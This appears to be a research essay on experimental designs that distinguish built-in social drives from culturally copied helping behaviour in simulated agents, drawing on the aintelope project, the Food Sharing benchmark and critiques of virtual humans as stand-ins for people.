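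To test whether the founders still influence the result, the researcher could start other villages with founders scripted to share or to hoard. *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance* describes a finch colony in which all ten founding males sang close copies of one song, so the researchers knew its starting culture. If villages with opposite founders still behave differently after several generations, their behaviour partly reflects how they began. If they converge, the cause lies in what the learners and their world have in common.

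One village is also too few to estimate the prior from. If the prior is 0.6 and each child learns from one adult by sampling, a single chain still ends in hoarding four times out of ten. The researcher would need about 200 independent chains to have a good chance of distinguishing that bias from an even split. Two hundred children in one village would not be a substitute, because they learn from the same adults.

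The researcher should also vary how many acts each child sees and how reliable those acts are. If the long-run rate of sharing changes, it does not simply equal the children's prior. Identical children might show no bias after reliable demonstrations but all share after unreliable ones.

Griffiths and Kalish's learners receive no rewards, but the village children do. A child with a care drive may copy a hoarder, see its neighbour go hungry, and change its behaviour because the neighbour's distress lowers its reward. The drive can therefore influence each generation through experience as well as through what the child infers from others. Ordinary payoffs, such as getting food in return for sharing, can do the same. The researcher still needs a no-drive control, here a second set of villages with the same founders. If people in both sets always share, this might hide an effect of the drive,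 so the researcher should repeat the comparison where sharing brings the giver no return.

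## Experiments that separate built-in social drives from copied behaviour

Comparing villages with and without a care drive shows whether the drive makes a difference in those villages, but not what it would do among different adults or how much the adults contribute. To find out both, the researcher has to vary the drive and the adults in the same experiment.

### Six kinds of upbringing

A factorial design combines every setting of one factor with every setting of another. In the village, the child's care drive is either on or off, and the child grows up among kind adults, selfish adults or no demonstrators. Kind adults bring food and water to the sick, and selfish adults walk past them. When there are no demonstrators, the only other villagers are patients, who never help anyone. Children with the drive off are the no-drive controls.

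The adults should follow a script, because adults that learn might change in response to the child, and adults with a drive of their own would confound the two factors. When the children have grown up, the researcher leaves each one alone with a sick stranger and records whether it helps. The table gives invented figures for the share of children who help.

| | No demonstrators | Selfish adults | Kind adults |
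|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Drive on | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Added by the drive | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Among kind adults, 80 per cent of children with the drive help, but so do 70 per cent of children without it. A researcher who raised only children with the drive, and only among kind adults, would miss this comparison and might credit the drive. Throughout the table, the adults make a larger difference than the drive. Replacing selfish adults with kind ones raises the share of children who help by 65 percentage points among those without the drive and by 55 among those with it.

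The drive adds least to helping among kind adults (bottom row), partly because most children there help even without it. It cuts the share of children who fail to help by about a third both without demonstrators (from 0.95 to 0.65) and among kind adults (from 0.30 to 0.20). We would expect this if the drive and the adults' example were independent reasons to help and a child needed only one of them. Among selfish adults the drive cuts that share by only about a fifth, apparently because the children copy the adults' indifference, which works against the drive.

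*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) crosses two objectives, self-interest and total welfare, with different rules for language-model agents requesting shares of a common resource. When agents could see a cap on requests, those with a low true need asked for exactly the cap in 7 of 256 decisions under self-interest and 16 of 256 under total welfare. When the rules also included a norm of requesting only what one needs, none of these agents asked for exactly the cap under either objective. A study limited to groups with the norm would have found no sign that the objective mattered. The counts are too small to rank the two objectives, and an objective in a prompt differs from a drive that shapes an agent throughout its training.

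### Identical children in opposite villages

Animal researchers separate inheritance from upbringing by cross-fostering, which means raising young with foster parents unlike their own. The experiment that raised striped zebrafish among stripeless companions used this method. In a simulation, the researcher can go further and copy a child before its first day, including its starting weights and drives, then place one copy in each of two villages with opposite norms.

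If each copy adopts the custom of its own village, upbringing explains the difference between them, since nothing else differed at the start. The drive may still have had an effect, which the researcher can detect by comparing how easily the children learn each custom. Suppose adults in one village carry the sick indoors, adults in the other carry them out beyond the fence, and both acts take the same effort and earn the same reward. A child without a care drive should learn the two customs about equally fast. A child with the drive loses reward whenever it sees a patient suffering outside, so it should learn the kind custom sooner and the cruel one slowly or incompletely.

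The cruel custom might be harder to learn for some unrelated reason, such as patients struggling, so the researcher also needs copies without the drive in both villages. The researcher should also test a pair of neutral customs, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round the well, much like the two-action test in GoalCycle3D. If children with the drive learn the neutral customs faster too, the drive may simply have made them pay more attention to adults.

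A further experiment moves the children to the other village halfway through their upbringing. If they have a care drive, children who move from the cruel village to the kind one should change their habits faster than children who move the other way. Without the drive, both groups should take about equally long.

However, a habit that appears in both villages after cross-fostering might come from the drive, the learning algorithm, or payoffs that the villages share. In the berry-field experiment, for example, hostility to free-riders could look inborn although nobody had built it in.

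### Situations nobody demonstrated

Faithful copying can fail when a child faces a situation the adults never did. Suppose every illness in the village so far has responded to food and water, and then a patient arrives who is cold and can only be relieved by a blanket. A child that has learned only to bring food will still do that. A child with a care drive may also bring food at first, but it keeps losing reward while the patient shivers, so it has a reason to try something else.

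The researcher should let the children keep learning during this test. Only children with the drive get a signal from it when they succeed, so the comparison is more about how much the children improve over many cold patients than about how they respond to the first one.

This experiment also needs children without the drive, because a child might copy a goal rather than specific actions. A child without the drive might learn from kind adults that the aim is to end distress, and look for a blanket on its own. It would then do well on the first cold patient, but it should not keep improving unless helping brings some other reward.

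Another test separates cues that always occurred together during the upbringing. If every patient in the village wore a bandage, "help people in distress" and "help people with bandages" led to the same acts, much as "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other player" did in GoalCycle3D. The researcher can present one person who is bandaged but content and another who is distressed but has no bandage. A child with a care drive would tend to help the distressed person, but a copier might help either. Helping the distressed person is therefore consistent with both a drive and copying, while helping the bandaged person shows that something other than distress guided the child.

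### After the adults leave

Children who still help on the day the adults leave may have a drive to help or only a stored habit, and the researcher has to wait longer to find out which. To extend the invented example, suppose that the kind adults leave, the children keep learning, and a child who helps a patient gives up a little food that nobody replaces.

| Raised among kind adults | Day the adults leave | Much later |
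|---|---|---|
| Drive off | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Drive on | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On the first day, the children with the drive and those without it behave much alike. Later, the children without the drive stop helping because they have learned that it leaves them with less food. The children with the drive settle at 0.55, compared with 0.35 for children who had the drive but never had a demonstrator. The extra 0.20 depends on both the demonstrations and the drive, because the adults showed the children an effective way to help and the drive gave them a reason to keep using it.

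In this test, helping has to leave the helper worse off. Otherwise training doesn't discourage the habit, and a child without a built-in drive to help might keep helping indefinitely. The children also have to keep experimenting. A child that always helps never finds out that it would be better off if it stopped, so its habit may persist.

The result also depends on how the agent learns. An agent that learns only from reward will tend to lose an unrewarded habit, but the habit might last if the designers also rewarded the agent for acting as it predicts others would. So if the habit fades in a simulation without this added reward, that does not refute a reader's argument to Byrnes that children absorb kindness by immersion.

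### Whom the child copies, and at what cost

Byrnes's distinction between copying for information and copying out of admiration suggests another test. The researcher could let a child choose between two adults with different habits. One reliably finds food but ignores the child, while the other is warm towards the child but often finds none. A child that copies to get food should learn to imitate the first adult. A child that wants approval should also imitate the warm adult in matters that bring no food, such as which hat to wear. The warm adult must never feed the child, or the child could learn to value warmth as a sign of food.

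The researcher can also measure how much a child will give up. If its reward is the task reward plus w times the relief it brings to others, helping is worthwhile as long as

w × relief > cost of helping

With w at 0.5 and a relief of 4 units, a child that correctly weighs relief against cost should help until the cost reaches 2 units of food. If w rises to 1, it should help until the cost reaches 4. Changing w in several steps is more informative than switching it on and off, because the specification then predicts how far the stopping point should move each time. A child that helps from habit might also tolerate a cost for a while, but w doesn't directly affect where it stops.

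The calculation leaves out later effects, such as patients returning the favour. It also assumes that the child has learned what it loses by each act. Unlike the GoalCycle3D agent with its bad guide, the children should therefore face the new losses while they can still learn, and for long enough that their choices settle.

### Drives that work through other people

A serious objection to this plan is that some drives do nothing without culture. A child's desire for approval is useless if no one around the child approves of anything. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, which would also have no effect on an agent alone. If researchers judge these drives by what they do in isolation, the drives will appear worthless.

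Suppose that the drive in the example is a wish for approval, and that adults approve of whatever they do themselves. The figures are again invented:

| | No demonstrators | Selfish adults | Kind adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Drive on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The drive adds nothing to the helping rate in isolation and 0.20 among kind adults. Its average effect over the three settings is about 0.07, which doesn't match its effect in any of them. Among selfish adults, the drive may well reduce children's helping, but the rate is already so low that a reduction would be hard to detect.

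The measure that answers the objection is the interaction, the amount by which the drive changes a child's response to its group:

interaction = (kind − selfish, drive on) − (kind − selfish, drive off)

The interaction for the care drive is (0.80 − 0.25) − (0.70 − 0.05) = −0.10, so children with the drive depend slightly less on the adults around them. For the wish for approval it is (0.90 − 0.05) − (0.70 − 0.05) = +0.20, so children with that drive depend on them more. The two drives produce similar behaviour among kind adults, but their interactions have opposite signs. A researcher should still report the drive's effect in each setting alongside the interaction, because the limits at 0 and 1 can distort it, as they did in the bottom row of the first table.

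A drive may also affect children indirectly, by changing what adults do and so the culture in which the next generation grows up. Experiments with scripted adults leave out this effect. To include it, the researcher has to give the drive to everyone in some villages and to nobody in others, start both from naive founders, and compare them after several generations. Suppose the villages with the care drive become kind and the others never do. Using the rates in the first table, children in the two kinds of village then differ by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, although the drive added at most 0.30 in any single setting.

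That 0.75 has no single split between instinct and culture, because the shares depend on which the researcher adds first. If the drive comes first and the kind adults second, the drive accounts for 0.30 and the adults for 0.45. In the other order, the adults account for 0.65 and the drive for 0.10. Both splits are correct. The comparison of whole villages can't replace the comparison among scripted adults, or the reverse, because the first shows what the drive would do to a society and the second shows what it does to a child in a given society.

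### What aintelope planned, built and found

The aintelope project began in 2022 with three volunteers from Hamburg. They wanted to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in one agent, and to test whether agents with instincts train faster than agents without them. They then planned to show that a few instincts could produce prosocial behaviour in groups. Ideally, the agents would behave as though they valued altruism or honesty. The planned comparison of training times included a control without instincts, but no published plan varied both the instincts and the demonstrators.

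In its first status report, aintelope describes 2023 as a year of slow, steady work that was unpaid until September. The team improved a simulated savanna, worked on agents with several instincts at once and ran experiments meant to speed up learning. It also discussed cultural learning and how to encode instincts. The report contains no measurements of social behaviour. The Foresight Institute then paid two members for six months.

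In the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, the project's founder says the team started with its own experiments but later decided to concentrate on a toolkit that other researchers can use to test agents. He still describes the mission as trying out different sets of motives in different environments. Foresight Institute's short profile, *Gunnar Zarncke*, lists a talk he gave about the project in 2026.

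Roland Pihlakas's *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024) describes eight main benchmark environments on a small grid. Most concern an agent's own needs, such as eating neither too little nor too much, and only Food Sharing tests cooperation. In it, two agents share a 5-by-5 grid with one food tile, which never runs out but can feed only one agent at a time. An agent gains points when it eats and when the other agent eats, and loses points for hunger and for moving.

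Pihlakas ran each configuration of the reinforcement learning agents 100 times, with about a million training steps per run. Agents trained and tested either on changing layouts or on one fixed layout. The table gives some average scores.

| Agent | Changing layouts | Fixed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | −87.5 | −87.6 |
| DQN, best version | −81.8 | −5.5 |
| PPO, best version | −88.9 | −3.6 |
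| GPT-4o-mini, a language model | 11.4 | – |
| Hand-written rules | 41.5 | 48.5 |

DQN and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and PPO also trained the Goal Cycle agents. On changing layouts, neither did much better than chance. Their gains on the fixed layout may come partly from memorising positions, since they were tested on the layout they trained on. The language model did far better than DQN and PPO, but Pihlakas could run only one trial, and the human text the model was trained on may have included a good deal about taking turns.

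The score combines four kinds of points, so an agent may score badly because it occupied the food tile, because it let the other eat and went hungry, or because it never learned to find food. A low score therefore doesn't show that an agent was selfish. The benchmark also rewards sharing directly, much like a reward function with a positive weight on its social term. Pihlakas did not compare this with a version without that reward, so a high score doesn't show a social instinct. No agent had a demonstrator to copy.

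The benchmark could still support a factorial test with modest changes. In half of the runs, the researcher could remove the points for the other agent's meals from the reward and count those meals separately to measure sharing. The hand-written agent, which already shares well, could be the kind demonstrator, and a simple program that stays on the food tile could be the selfish one.

### Seeds, hidden help and payoffs

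Pihlakas reports that DQN agents sometimes did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. The Goal Cycle agents, too, mostly either reached the level of the experts or learned almost nothing. An average describes such bimodal outcomes poorly because they fall into two separate groups. A helping rate of 0.35 may mean that about a third of the children always help, or that every child helps about a third of the time, and these are different claims about a drive. Researchers should therefore test each child many times and report each child's results separately.

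Bimodal outcomes also require many runs, each with its own random seed. If a failure occurs in 5 per cent of runs, a study with ten runs has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Suppose that each child in the first table is in effect either a helper or not. By the usual standard, a test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the researcher needs roughly:

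- 25 children in each group to detect the drive's effect without demonstrators (0.05 against 0.35);
- 290 children in each group to detect it among kind adults (0.70 against 0.80);
- 470 children in each group to detect the interaction of −0.10.

Six groups of 290 runs, each as long as GoalCycle3D's full training, would take over half a million hours, so a test this large needs a much simpler world, perhaps a grid like the one in Food Sharing. The researcher could also use fewer runs with more extreme settings, such as a larger w, but might then be studying a drive stronger than any the specification proposes.

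The label "drive off" can also be misleading. If the children without a drive have an attention loss like the GoalCycle3D agent's, they still have a built-in mechanism that concerns other people, and it may act as a hidden instinct. Other built-in help is less visible. The GoalCycle3D sensor identified the kind of object each ray had hit, so the agent never had to work out which shapes were players. In the village, the program that computes the care drive reads each patient's distress directly from the simulation. The designer has then solved the symbol grounding problem for the child, although Byrnes regards it as the hard part.

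The remedy is to list every social component that the designers supplied and vary the important ones as separate factors. Testing each group with the attention loss on and off, for example, increases the design from six groups to twelve. If the drive has an effect only when the attention loss is on, the researcher should report the loss as part of the specification.

Payoffs may reward kindness whatever the child feels, for example if patients who recover share their food. According to *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, which is about AI models, investigations in a confounded environment often identify only the confound, not the model's actual motives. The group with no drive and no demonstrators partly guards against this. If it helped at a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.05, something in the village would be rewarding help.

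A low rate in that group does not rule the problem out, though. A child may not discover alone that bringing water to the sick benefits the helper, but learn it from kind adults, as the Goal Cycle novices learned from experts where the reward was. This could account for part of the 0.70 in the first table. To check, the researcher could repeat the experiment in a village where patients leave for good as soon as they recover. If children without the drive then help much less, they had been copying for their own gain.

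### From simulated villages to people

The researcher may have done all this and found that one specification passes every test. Byrnes wants to know how human instincts work, so the remaining step is from the simulated children to real ones. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, argue that researchers cannot yet justify this step. They criticise the use of virtual humans as stand-ins for people in research, much as biologists use mice, and they name five respects in which the two would have to be sufficiently alike:

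- their control structures, the mechanisms that decide what to do next;
- their surroundings and the way they experience them through a body;
- their evolutionary and personal histories;
- their social and cultural contexts;
- their institutions, such as courts and schools, which do part of people's thinking for them.

Similar behaviour is not enough to show that people work the same way as a simulation. Kugele and colleagues compare a wind-up pocket watch with a program that draws one. After watching the hands for a few hours, anyone could write a few lines of code that reproduce their movement. But the program would not predict what happens when someone tightens the hairspring or the room gets hot, and it would not stop after a few days without winding. A specification that matches the helping rates of real children could be a copy of this kind. Testing in new situations is like tightening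 the spring, but in the village the researcher does this only to the simulated child. To find out whether people work the same way, someone would have to make a comparable change for people too.

Kugele and colleagues point out that we do not directly know which drives evolution gave us, and that modern life makes them hard to uncover. A designer of simulated agents has to guess both the drives and the starting abilities that go with them, and a wrong guess about one can hide a wrong guess about the other.

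Helping also depends on social context. In experiments by Latané and Darley, which Kugele and colleagues recount, people tended to help less when others were present, because responsibility spread over the group. In the village design, each child meets a sick stranger alone, so a specification that predicts the outcome of this test may predict behaviour in a crowd badly. The researcher could add bystanders to the final test and see whether children with the drive also help less. A match with human behaviour would be stronger evidence if nobody had adjusted the specification to produce it.

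Such generalisations are uncertain even when they are made from animals, which share a long ancestry with people. Kugele and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 8 per cent of promising cancer treatments from animal studies have succeeded in people. They also discuss the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and an almost completely mapped wiring diagram. Several teams have tried to simulate the worm, but none has come close to reproducing its full range of behaviour.

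Kugele and colleagues recommend starting with "animats", simple artificial animals with needs of their own, such as food, warmth and perhaps social acceptance. Researchers judge an animat by how well it meets its needs, and it need not resemble a real species. They then make its world harder and look for the smallest addition to the animat that allows it to cope. This is close to aintelope's original proposal. A factorial test fits the approach well, because it can show whether a drive changes helping in a given simulated village, whether or not the agents resemble people.

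Part of Kugele and colleagues' critique is out of date. They thought that simulating societies of individual people was far beyond any current technology, but language-model agents now talk, trade and write rules for one another in worlds such as *TerraLingua*. Pretraining brings these agents closer to human social and cultural contexts, but it also means they cannot be used to simulate a child raised without human culture.

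The objection is weaker for animals that researchers can rear under controlled conditions. The Building a Mind Lab at Indiana University measures how abilities develop in newborn chicks and then builds artificial agents to match these benchmarks. If a specification predicts the effects of an upbringing that no chick has had, the researchers can raise chicks that way and check. Researchers cannot do this with children. Adoption moves children between families, but nobody assigns them at random to villages with opposite norms, and no experimenter can switch off a child's wish to be liked. A simulation can show that a proposed human drive would be enough to produce a behaviour, and it can suggest what to look for. Evidence that people have the drive has to come from studying people, for instance by locating the brain circuit that Byrnes proposes, which nobody has yet found.
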